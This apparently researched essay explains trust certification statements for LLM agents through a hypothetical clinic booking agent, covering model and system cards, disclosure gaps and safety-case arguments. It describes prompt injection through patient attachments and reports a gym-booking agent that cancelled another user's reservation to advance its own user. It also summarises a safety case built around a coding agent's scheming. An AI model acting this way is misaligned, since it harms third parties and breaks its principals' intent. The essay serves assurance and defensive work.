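# Trust certification statements for LLM agents: purpose, defenses, residual risks and deployment restrictions

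## What a trust certification statement contains and who writes it

A trust certification statement is a short document that an organization signs before it puts an AI agent to work. It describes what the agent is for, whom it serves, which defenses the organization relies on, which risks remain and how severe they are, and when the agent must not run. It records the grounds for deciding whether the agent may run in a given setting, so that people who had no part in the decision, such as a regulator, an insurer, or the patients whose appointments the agent handles, can check them.

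The term "trust certification statement" has no settled meaning, and no single standard sets its form. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) notes that aircraft, cars and medical devices have standards that require checks on their software before use, but enterprise AI agents do not yet. Similar documents go by other names. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asks financial institutions for a written "assurance conclusion" on each high-risk deployment. It would cover the system and its operating limits, the evidence, the residual risks, the conditions of approval, the person accountable, and the changes that require a new review. The company has a commercial interest in such reviews, but its list is sensible, and it does not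 insist on any particular certification scheme.

### How an LLM agent works

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading mail, querying records or making bookings. The exact boundaries of the term are not settled. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organizations that deploy agents, lists the usual parts as a model, written instructions that set its role and limits, a memory, and tools that connect it to other systems.

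A hypothetical clinic uses a booking agent to handle 20,000 messages a month from registered adult patients. The agent reads the messages and their attachments, looks up, books, moves and cancels appointments, and replies to patients. It gives no medical advice and passes any message that mentions symptoms to a nurse.

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic asking to move her Tuesday appointment to later in the week. The software places her message in the model's input, along with the clinic's standing instructions and anything relevant from memory. The model outputs a request for a tool to look up her appointments, and ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the input. The model then picks another step, perhaps a search for free slots on Thursday, and the loop continues until the patient has a new appointment and a reply, or until a stopping rule ends the run. *Trustworthy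 Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its working definition of an agent, along with the condition that people check on the agent far less often than it acts; if a receptionist had to approve every lookup, the clinic would have little need for the agent.

Because of that condition, an agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's. If a chatbot gives the patient the wrong opening hours, she can usually check them, but an agent that cancels her appointment by mistake changes the clinic's records, and another patient may have the slot before anyone notices.

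A similar incident happened with a gym's booking system in August 2026. An Australian man was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to book fitness classes, and asked whether he could move up a waiting list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent found the system never checked whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the head of the list, and this worked, moving its user from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it could not. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that the agent had also found a flaw that let it book him into classes months past the system's normal limit. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, treated the incident as specification gaming, in which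 an agent completes a task through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant.

The agency's notice and the Tom's Hardware article are both based on a report by ABC News, so neither confirms the other, and one incident with one man's personal assistant is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. But nobody attacked this agent. It had an ordinary booking task and access to a cancel function, as the clinic's agent does.

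Other people can also steer an agent on purpose. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction, though no authorized person gave it. It works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, as Syed and colleagues explain; both reach the model as words in the same input. At the clinic, a letter attached to a patient's email might contain an instruction to include tomorrow's patient list in the reply. The model might follow it, even though a receptionist would find it bizarre. The patient may only be forwarding what an attacker wrote. Six national cyber agencies describe the same route, through phishing emails, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The clinic can't solve this by telling the agent to stop reading what patients send, because the agent needs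 to read it to do its job.

### Who writes the statement, and what they cannot see

An agent usually involves three kinds of organization: a developer that trains the model, a vendor that builds the agent around the model and sells it, and a deployer, here the clinic, that puts the agent to use under its own authority. Real supply chains include other companies, such as those that supply tools, and one organization can fill several roles. For example, a hospital group that builds its own booking agent is both vendor and deployer.

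The deployer writes the statement because only the deployer knows the setting, such as who the patients are, what the booking system allows, which permissions it granted, and how soon a nurse reads the messages that the agent passes on. The deployer is also responsible for the outcome. IMDA holds that organizations remain accountable for the actions of agents they deploy, and sometimes they are also legally liable. In a Vietnamese case that Tuan and Sanyal describe, the bank rather than its vendor is liable for a sanctions match that a screening agent misses.

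So the deployer signs for a system that it sees only in part. A clinic that buys its agent normally can't see what data the developer trained the model on or which behavior the training rewarded. It may receive a summary of the vendor's tests, but seldom the test cases or the failures, and the vendor did not run those tests on the clinic's booking system. In a case study that IMDA published, the drug company MSD likewise assumes that vendors have tested their agents on their own platforms but perhaps not on actions that cross platforms, and by default it keeps each vendor's agent inside that vendor's platform.

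Model changes are harder still to catch. A bought agent often calls a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company can replace the model without any visible change on the clinic's screens. Test results from March may then no longer apply to the system in use in June. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, makes its in-house AI team responsible for monitoring model changes, rather than the staff who use the agent. A small clinic has no such team, so its contract would have to require notice of changes.

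For opaque products, IMDA advises demanding disclosures about capabilities and data handling, as well as technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. Where these are missing, it advises choosing another product or narrowing the use. It seems right for the deployer to also mark in the statement which facts it checked itself and which it took on the vendor's word, because a reader would otherwise give both the same weight.

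The word "certification" can mislead because it has a strict meaning and a looser one. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 describes an attestation as a statement, issued after a decision, that something has met specified requirements (reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*). It reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party (reproduced in Gaia-X's *Certification*), so a clinic that signs for its own agent issues a declaration. In everyday usage, such a declaration by the organization responsible for the system is often called first-party certification, to distinguish it from third-party certification by an independent body.

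An independent certificate gives more assurance than a declaration only on the matters it covers. HITRUST, which certifies information security, says in a draft that its AI cybersecurity certification covers most of the security duties in the European Union's AI Act to some degree, but leaves out fundamental rights, safety and ethics. If the clinic's vendor held that certificate, the clinic would learn something about the vendor's security but very little about whether the agent cancels the right appointment. According to a note to the ISO definition, neither a declaration nor a certificate is a legal guarantee by itself.

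### The five elements

Whoever signs it, the statement has five parts:

- Purpose: the tasks the agent performs, and the neighboring tasks it must leave alone.
- Users: the people it serves, and those it does not.
- Defenses: the measures that make a harmful outcome less likely or less severe. The word covers model training and filters as well as permissions and human approval.
- Residual risks: the risks that remain when the listed defenses are in place and working as described, each with its severity, meaning how bad the outcome is if it happens.
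- Deployment restrictions: the conditions under which nobody may start the agent, or somebody must stop it.

A deployer can't fill these in one at a time, because each depends on the others. Purpose comes first because it determines the risks. The clinic agent cancels appointments and looks up visits, so it can cancel the wrong appointment or reveal one patient's visit to another. An agent that only answered questions about opening hours could do neither. Purpose also helps the deployer judge which permissions are excessive. A calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, has more access than its purpose requires. The choice of users also affects the risks. Registered patients have records that the clinic can check a message against, although a match does not prove who typed it. If the clinic later opened the agent to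 parents who book for their children, it would have to work out who may act for whom, and the old list of risks would be out of date.

Defenses reduce those risks, usually without removing them. Suppose the clinic's booking system refuses every cancellation unless the appointment belongs to the patient who wrote. Text hidden in an attachment can no longer make the agent cancel a stranger's visit, however the model interprets it, but it can still make the agent cancel the sender's own. That remaining risk belongs under residual risk. IMDA uses the term in much the same sense, warns that some risk always remains, and leaves the organization to judge whether it is tolerable.

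To make that judgment, the clinic has to rate severity separately from likelihood. If one message in a thousand led to a wrong booking, 20 patients a month would have one, and how serious that is depends on which appointments are affected. General risk categories are not much help. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, and the clinic's agent belongs to two of them: "moderate", which includes scheduling, and "critical", which includes healthcare. IMDA uses meeting scheduling as its example of an action that is easy to reverse, but also warns that wrong medical appointments may affect a patient's health. Both points hold, because a routine check-up booked for the wrong day can be fixed with a phone call, whereas a lost follow-up after a worrying test result could delay treatment. A single severity rating for "booking errors" would therefore hide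 the most serious cases.

The residual risks determine the deployment restrictions. The clinic might accept the risk that the agent misreads a message about symptoms, but only because a nurse sees the messages it passes on within the hour. In that case the agent must not run when no nurse is on duty. Restrictions also have to cover failures of the defenses, because the definition of residual risk assumes that the defenses work as described. If the check on who owns an appointment goes down for maintenance, the figures in the statement no longer apply, and the agent has to stop cancelling appointments until the check is back. Sometimes no workable restriction makes the risk acceptable to the clinic. The clinic then has to narrow the agent's purpose, for instance by having staff open the attachments, and reassess the defenses, residual risks and restrictions.

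A trust certification statement can be viewed in three ways. One view treats it as a disclosure, like a product label, in which the clinic reports the facts and readers draw their own conclusions. Another treats it as the conclusion of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, so the clinic has to defend the verdict as well as the facts. The third treats it as a certificate that the agent met the requirements of a standard, and its worth depends on the standard and on whoever did the checking. If a filter is weak, for example, the clinic can simply report this in a disclosure, but in a safety case it has to show that the agent is safe enough anyway, while a certificate records whether the filter meets the requirement. The views also differ on how narrowly to state the purpose and the users, which defenses the clinic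 may count, how it should assess the remaining risks and rate their severity, when the agent must stay switched off, who signs, and how long the signature remains valid.

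## The statement as disclosure: cards and labels

One reason to treat the statement as a disclosure, and leave the verdict to its readers, is that readers care about different risks. An insurer wants to know what a bad month of bookings might cost. A patient who visits the clinic about an HIV infection mostly cares whether the agent could reveal the visit. A verdict of "approved" settles the trade-off between these risks for both of them without showing how. If the clinic publishes the facts instead, each can weigh them, and anyone who thinks the clinic was too lax can point to the relevant line in the statement.

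Disclosure also takes fairly little work, since the clinic needs no auditor and no theory of what counts as safe enough. If every deployer fills in the same fields, a hospital can compare two booking agents much more easily than it could from two essays that each argue for safety. If the agent later gains a new tool, a reader can see which lines are out of date, which a badge would not show.

### From model cards to system cards

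The idea comes from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a machine learning model. A model card covers the model's intended use, performance and limitations, according to *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025). FactSheets, which Matthew Arnold and colleagues published the same year as the model card, added the model's origin, safety and security. They borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product, so they closely resemble the statement that the clinic signs.

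System cards then extended disclosure from the model to the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalizing the idea and gives a good reason for it. The risk of an assistant that searches company documents often depends more on who is allowed to open the database than on the model. Likewise, the risk of the clinic's agent often depends more on access to the booking system than on the model.

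In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This result is old and covers models rather than agents, but readers of a trust statement most need to know about limitations and evaluation.

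### What current formats cover

Three recent formats cover whole systems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that a vendor's tools would largely generate as they build the product. *AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) defines an "Agent Card" for health agents in a formal vocabulary, so that a computer could search many cards for, say, every agent that works without human review. The TechOps application template is longer, because Lucaj and colleagues designed it to supply the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

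| Element | Hazard-Aware System Card | AGENT-O Agent Card | TechOps application template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intent and scope | Tasks, settings, intended actions | Purpose, deployment context, capabilities |
| Users | Part of the intent | Users and populations | Target users |
| Defenses | Guardrails for each hazard | Human review, escalation, fallback | Preventive and protective measures, human oversight |
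| Residual risks | Hazards with a probability, no severity | Risks and incidents, no severity rating described | Likelihood and severity, no separate entry for what remains |
| Deployment restrictions | Out-of-scope uses | Excluded uses | Prohibited uses, emergency override |

Sidhpurwala and colleagues leave severity off their card because, they argue, nobody can judge a hazard's impact without knowing the setting. The card gives only the probability that the hazard occurs for a given input. This seems right for a vendor. The clinic can learn from the vendor's card how often the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a letter, but it must judge the severity itself.

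*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) offers a planning template that comes closer to what the clinic needs. For each task, project teams rate the likelihood and impact of each risk separately and mark the risk as identified, mitigated, accepted or resolved. An accepted risk is roughly a residual risk, although some risk can also remain after mitigation.

The worked example in *Blueprints of Trust* shows how easily a card can omit the residual risk. Users trick a fictional health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developers give the hazard an identification number, make a screening model more sensitive to celebrity names, change the chatbot's instructions, and publish a new version of the card that lists all of this. The new version describes the changes clearly but includes no figure for how often the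 trick still works, which a clinic would want to know before relying on the fix.

For an agent, tools and permissions matter at least as much as hazards, but the Red Hat card makes the description of the "agentic architecture" optional. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) make this information the focus of a prototype card, which they compare to a nutrition label. The card names the agent's owner, the tools and other agents it interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. One of the ten practitioners they interviewed, who works in health care, described how an agent can inherit the permissions of the person who built it, so that a colleague with no right to see patient records can get them by using the agent. A list of the agent's permissions would show this access to anyone who read it. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo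 AI, which sells AI governance software, and they did not test whether the card prevents such leaks.

None of the three formats in the table has a clear place for the conditions under which the agent must not run. They can exclude uses such as medical advice, but that limits what the agent does while it runs, not whether it may run when, for example, no nurse is on duty. This gap follows from leaving the decision to deploy to the reader. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect a customer's software to read the card and block a release if, for instance, a hazard has no recorded mitigation status. Lobentanzer leaves enforceable rules to a separate document, the Policy Card.

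A format built only to inform works for a vendor's card, because the deployer reads the card and then decides whether to use the agent. Most readers of the clinic's statement can't switch the agent off. A patient can at most phone instead of writing. So when the clinic lists the conditions under which the agent must not run, it is making a promise, and an information-only format has no obvious place for it.

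Fuller coverage also takes more work. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners about the TechOps templates, and seven worried that documents covering the whole life of a system would overwhelm someone responsible for one part of it. One developer objected to listing unsuitable uses because developers can hardly predict them. Lucaj's team kept that section because it helps settle liability and shows what the developers optimized the system for. A deployer should find unsuitable uses easier to predict, since the clinic's receptionists already know what patients ask for when they write about an appointment.

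### What agent developers disclose

These formats are all proposals, so they don't show what companies publish voluntarily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines the public record on 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to act with little supervision, choose its own tools and be able to change things outside the conversation. It also had to be available to the public off the shelf for general tasks, and either attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer.

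Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each handled certain kinds of field rather than certain agents, which should make the entries comparable, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They wrote "None found" when they found nothing and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

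The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, but 135 of these gaps were among the 240 fields (eight per agent) that cover safety, evaluation and impact. Enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents, had 66 percent of these safety-related fields empty, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. A clinic would most likely buy from the enterprise group.

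The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The team found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and documented such tests for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex), which leaves four in neither count. The Index records usage restrictions in the same field as terms of service, privacy policies and AI-specific policies, so that field cannot be used to count how many developers state when customers should not use the agent.

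More autonomous agents did not come with much more disclosure. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and developers have disclosed a safety evaluation of agentic behavior for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because the Index's entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the model, Opus 4.5, not the agent. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks without approval steps once the user has started it, had no agent-specific evaluation and no third-party tests on record. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, and security researchers reported several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025.

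These figures don't measure how much testing companies do, since a company may test carefully and publish nothing. The Index covers only developers of general-purpose agents, as of the end of 2025, so a deployer with a booking agent would not appear in it. Still, most of the companies it covers are well funded and have reputations to protect, so smaller vendors are unlikely to volunteer more.

Research papers on health agents have similar gaps. Li and Tao had a language model, GPT-5.1, grade 279 of them for completeness. It rated 82.8 percent as incomplete on governance and safety, which includes human review, fallback and privacy, but only 25.8 percent as incomplete on evaluation. The papers came from two earlier reviews, and no panel of human reviewers settled the grades, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the difference between them is large enough to take seriously. Li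 and Tao also stress that a complete report does not indicate whether an agent is ready for use, a limit that applies to any disclosure format.

### A compulsory label for health software

US health care has tried making disclosure compulsory. ONC (2024), the federal health information technology office now called ASTP/ONC, set requirements for decision support in certified health software. Developers who supply predictive tools, including AI, have to give customers "source attributes", which Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* describes as information on how a tool was developed, trained and validated. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* says the government wanted clinical users to assess the algorithms' fairness, validity and safety themselves. This is almost purely a disclosure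 approach, and it applied widely because certified software supports care at more than 96 percent of US hospitals.

In December 2025, less than two years after publishing this requirement, ASTP/ONC proposed to remove it. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would also remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. Comments closed on February 27, 2026, and in August 2026 the office still described the change as a proposal. The requirement stands until a final rule takes effect, and Drummond Group advises developers not to remove the features before then.

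Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office's stated reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. Two years is little time to demonstrate utility, so the lack of it is weak evidence that the labels were useless. But a label is worth producing only if somebody reads it and acts differently, and advocates of disclosure tend to assume this happens.

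The burden of the labels on developers is hard to measure. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimates that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, about 4,000 each, but this covers all the proposed changes to certification, not just the labels.

The clinic's booking agent would probably fall outside the rule in any case, since it does not help anyone decide about care. The Coalition for Health AI, a private group of health systems and technology companies, has published a template for a voluntary label, called the Applied Model Card. A clinic could ask its vendor for one by contract, whatever happens to the federal rule.

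### What authors can leave out

A clinic could fill in every field truthfully and still mislead its readers. Suppose its vendor tested the agent with 100 messages that contained planted instructions, and the agent followed the instructions in two of them. The clinic copies this figure into its statement. But the vendor planted the instructions only in the message body, and the clinic's patients also send attachments, which nobody tested. The statement doesn't mention this gap because nobody required the clinic to explain why the test is relevant to its own risks.

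Real disclosures can be similarly thin. HubSpot, whose platform lets businesses build their own agents, reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test (a simulated attack) on its systems. Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

Defenders of disclosure can reasonably reply that fixed fields expose omissions that continuous prose would hide. The Index team could count 135 empty safety fields only because it had a list of fields. In an essay about safety, a missing test leaves no visible gap, and a fluent argument may dispel doubts that a blank field would have raised.

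But the reply works only if the form makes authors say whether they tested something and found nothing, did not test it, or will not disclose the result. The US rule fell short on this point. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that the office proposed requiring software to indicate clearly when source attributes from other parties were unavailable, but did not finalize that requirement.

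A statement can reasonably omit some details. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but share exact attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. They point to open-source software, where critics expected published code to help attackers but, they argue, scrutiny led to faster repairs. The comparison is imperfect because developers can usually patch a software flaw, while prompt injection exploits a weakness that all current models share to some degree. Still, the clinic can disclose that hidden instructions in attachments sometimes work without publishing a working example.

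Fixed fields can't reveal an omission that the form's designer did not foresee. For example, the form will show whether the tests cover every route by which text reaches the agent only if the designer thought to include a field for it. An insurer's engineer would probably ask about that anyway, but most patients would not know to ask, and perhaps neither would the manager who signs for the clinic.

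## The statement as the conclusion of a safety argument

If the clinic had been required to argue that its agent was safe, it could not have ignored the attachments so easily, because it would have had to explain why a test on message bodies was evidence about the letters that patients attach. It had no such explanation. Someone has to reason from the test result, "the agent followed two planted instructions out of 100", to the conclusion, "patients' data is safe enough". If the clinic discloses only the facts, each reader has to do this alone, knowing less about the clinic than the manager who signed the statement.

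On this view, a statement is only as good as the argument behind it. Two clinics could publish the same statement, one after months of testing and the other after an afternoon filling in a template, and a reader could tell them apart only by asking for the reasoning. The argument also helps when the vendor replaces the model, because the clinic can trace which conclusions depended on tests of the old model and repeat those tests. A clinic with only a list of facts would have to question all of them.

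Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers introduced them in the 1970s to explain how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to organize the argument around explicit claims.

### Claims, evidence and warrants

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the safety case. In it, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, such as a test result or a log. An argument step explains why evidence or smaller claims establish a larger claim. The steps form a tree with one claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

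Each step also depends on a warrant, the assumption that connects the smaller claims to the larger one. If engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the warrant is that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim and want evidence for it, as for any other claim. They also want every step to be deductive where possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims and the side claim are true. Anyone who doubts the top claim must then doubt something written in the argument.

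Take the claim that the clinic's agent does not disclose one patient's data to another. A three-level argument for it might look like this, with invented tests:

- The agent does not disclose one patient's data to another.
  - Its tools return only the records of the patient whose registered email address the message came from. Evidence: testers tried 500 times to make the tools return somebody else's record, and the booking system refused every time.
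  - It carries nothing over from one patient's messages to another's. Evidence: testers planted made-up names in some patients' messages and never found them in replies to other patients.
  - It can send replies only to the registered address. Evidence: the mail system's settings allow no other recipient, and a month of logs shows none.

The warrant is that if the agent can see only one patient's data and can write only to that patient's address, no other patient receives the data. This argument does not depend on whether the model resists prompt injection. A hidden instruction might make the agent try to retrieve tomorrow's patient list, but the tools would reject the request.

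How good is the evidence from the 500 attempts? Bloomfield and Rushby would ask whether it separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, uses two probabilities: *t*, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *f*, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. It divides their difference by their sum:

$$\frac{t - f}{t + f}$$

A value near 1 means strong evidence, a value near 0 means nearly worthless evidence, and a negative value counts against the claim.

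Suppose the vendor ran the 500 attempts on its own demonstration system. If the clinic's tools do block other patients' records, the vendor had perhaps a 95 percent chance of a clean result. If the clinic has set its permissions wrongly, the vendor would probably still have had a high chance, say 90 percent, because the mistake is in a different system. The measure is 0.05 divided by 1.85, or about 0.03. If testers instead used the clinic's own system, 500 attempts would very likely reveal wrong permissions. With a 5 percent chance of missing them, the measure rises to 0.90. These percentages are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally rather than calculating the answer.

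Bloomfield and Rushby are also wary of putting a number on confidence in the whole argument. In their simplest case, where all the steps are deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim below it. If the clinic is 95 percent sure of each of its three subclaims, it should be about 86 percent sure of the top claim, even if it has no doubts about the warrant. With 20 subclaims, the figure would be about 36 percent. More elaborate methods do not clearly help. In a review that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, Graydon and Holloway found that all 12 proposals they examined for calculating confidence in such arguments could produce implausible results.

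### How a defeater becomes a residual risk

A defeater is a reason to think that a claim may be false or that its support is inadequate. An undercutting defeater weakens the support. Testing on the vendor's demonstration system is an example, because the claim could still be true but the test provides little evidence for it. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a logged reply that contains another patient's appointment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds more general sources of doubt, including untreated hazards and the personal bias of the people who wrote the case.

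The clinic's argument has a defeater that testing the tools would not reveal. A married couple, both patients, share an email address. The husband writes to ask when his next appointment is. The agent attributes the message to his wife, looks up her record, and replies with the date of her visit to the HIV clinic. The tools returned one patient's records, no information carried over from another conversation, and the reply went to the registered address. The top claim is false even though all three subclaims are true, because the warrant assumed that only one patient reads each address.

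The clinic can answer part of this defeater by changing the system. It searches its records for shared addresses, blocks the agent from handling messages from them, and has receptionists reply instead. But some people can read a partner's separate account. Asking for a date of birth would not help much, since a husband usually knows his wife's. So part of the defeater remains, and the clinic has to decide what to do about it.

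According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a team must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. Until it has done so for all of them, the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim. The clinic therefore cannot sign while the remaining problem is still listed as an open question. If it accepts the doubt, it has to narrow the top claim to exclude people who can use the patient's own email account, and include that exception in the statement. The entry under residual risks might read: "Anyone who can use a patient's email account can ask the agent about that patient's appointments and receive an answer."

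To list a doubt about its safety argument as a residual risk, the clinic has to restate it as a risk to people. If the doubt is about the assumption that "only the patient reads this address", the entry has to describe who could learn what about whom. Some doubts are harder to restate this way. If the clinic is unsure whether its mail logs are complete, it can't point to a particular harm, but it should still tell the reader that it may not notice a leak.

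Reviewers also need to see why the clinic dismissed a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning behind each defeater, the assumptions involved, and its potential impact on the argument. If the clinic dismissed the problem of shared addresses because it believed only a few patients had them, a reviewer could check that belief against the patient list within minutes.

### A trial with a fictional deployer

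Deployers have published few safety cases for agents, so a recent trial with a fictional company is useful despite its limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of four spent 12 weeks on a safety case for the company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. The team was mainly testing a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case, but it had to build much of a case to do so. The method includes a "Personal Understanding Statement" from whoever makes the decision.

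The top claim was that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team defined unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. It allotted half of the 1 in 10,000 to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that doesn't, then split the second half evenly between mistakes and scheming (the agent covertly pursuing aims that RobotCorp does not share). It developed only the scheming branch in detail.

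The figures look more precise than they are. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge in their list of defeaters that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything. They also divide scheming into harm through product code and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, but give the whole 1 in 40,000 budget to product code, leaving none for the other systems. They call the case a work in progress, and an explicit budget at least lets readers find the error.

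RobotCorp first planned to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use and to rely on a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming. The team found serious defeaters in that case that it could not mitigate. It then limited the plan to a coding agent for the product development team and redrew the system boundary to include the robots' surroundings and RobotCorp's software development process. It still could not justify deployment, so it postponed that decision and considered instead whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

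The final table lists 18 defeaters, each with a target, a status and a severity. By my reading of the statuses, 17 remained unresolved, and one no longer applied because the team had withdrawn the assumption it attacked. A comparison with British government guidance on human insiders exposed further gaps, such as the possibility that an agent helps an outsider get access to company systems. Much of the evidence did not exist yet, and the team judged the case too immature for an analysis of residual risk.

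An honest safety case may leave the clinic without a statement it can sign. RobotCorp's safety case had a sensible structure and a clear top claim, but the company still could not deploy. The clinic can always make a disclosure, however, because it can report that it has no evidence.

### The missing safety cases for components

RobotCorp couldn't simply build on Google DeepMind's safety case, for reasons that would apply to most deployers. The case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which, as Barrett and colleagues point out, customers don't get with the model. It also concerned "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. And it still had unresolved defeaters, some of which its own authors had identified.

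In safety-critical industries such as cars and railways, the standard solution to this problem is for a component's supplier to state the conditions under which its safety claims hold. The buyer then builds its own safety case on those claims. Barrett and colleagues find that frontier AI developers do not currently supply such component safety cases. They want developers to provide explicit conditions of use, known failure modes, and test results for a specific configuration. The clinic could then cite the developer's evidence for claims about the model and concentrate on its own booking system. For now, it has to treat the model as untrustworthy and rely entirely on controls that it can test itself, as the data-disclosure argument does.

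Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer at Fulcrum Digital, a software company that builds on LLMs, told Business Standard in *AGI safety paradox* (2026) that a company's AI governance is only as strong as its model provider's transparency. He said companies should build independent oversight into their own deployments.

Developers have started to use safety cases more, though mostly for their own decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyze as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. Under its guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI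 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, including release to outside users. This should make the models that reach the clinic's vendor somewhat safer. But the clinic can use such a review in its own argument only if OpenAI shares the reasoning and the conditions under which it holds. The review also may not address the harms that concern the clinic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, and a model could be acceptable by those criteria while regularly sending patients the wrong appointment.

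### Paperwork for a decision already made

The best-known criticism of safety cases is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and the review concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over the safety case with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open.

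Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also complained that most writing on safety cases consisted of opinions or instructions, with little data on whether safety cases worked.

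Both objections apply to the clinic. By the time its manager writes the safety case, she may have paid the vendor and promised the receptionists fewer phone calls. Unlike the Nimrod engineers, she may also be tempted to have a language model write the case. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents produced this way can look coherent even when nobody understands the system.

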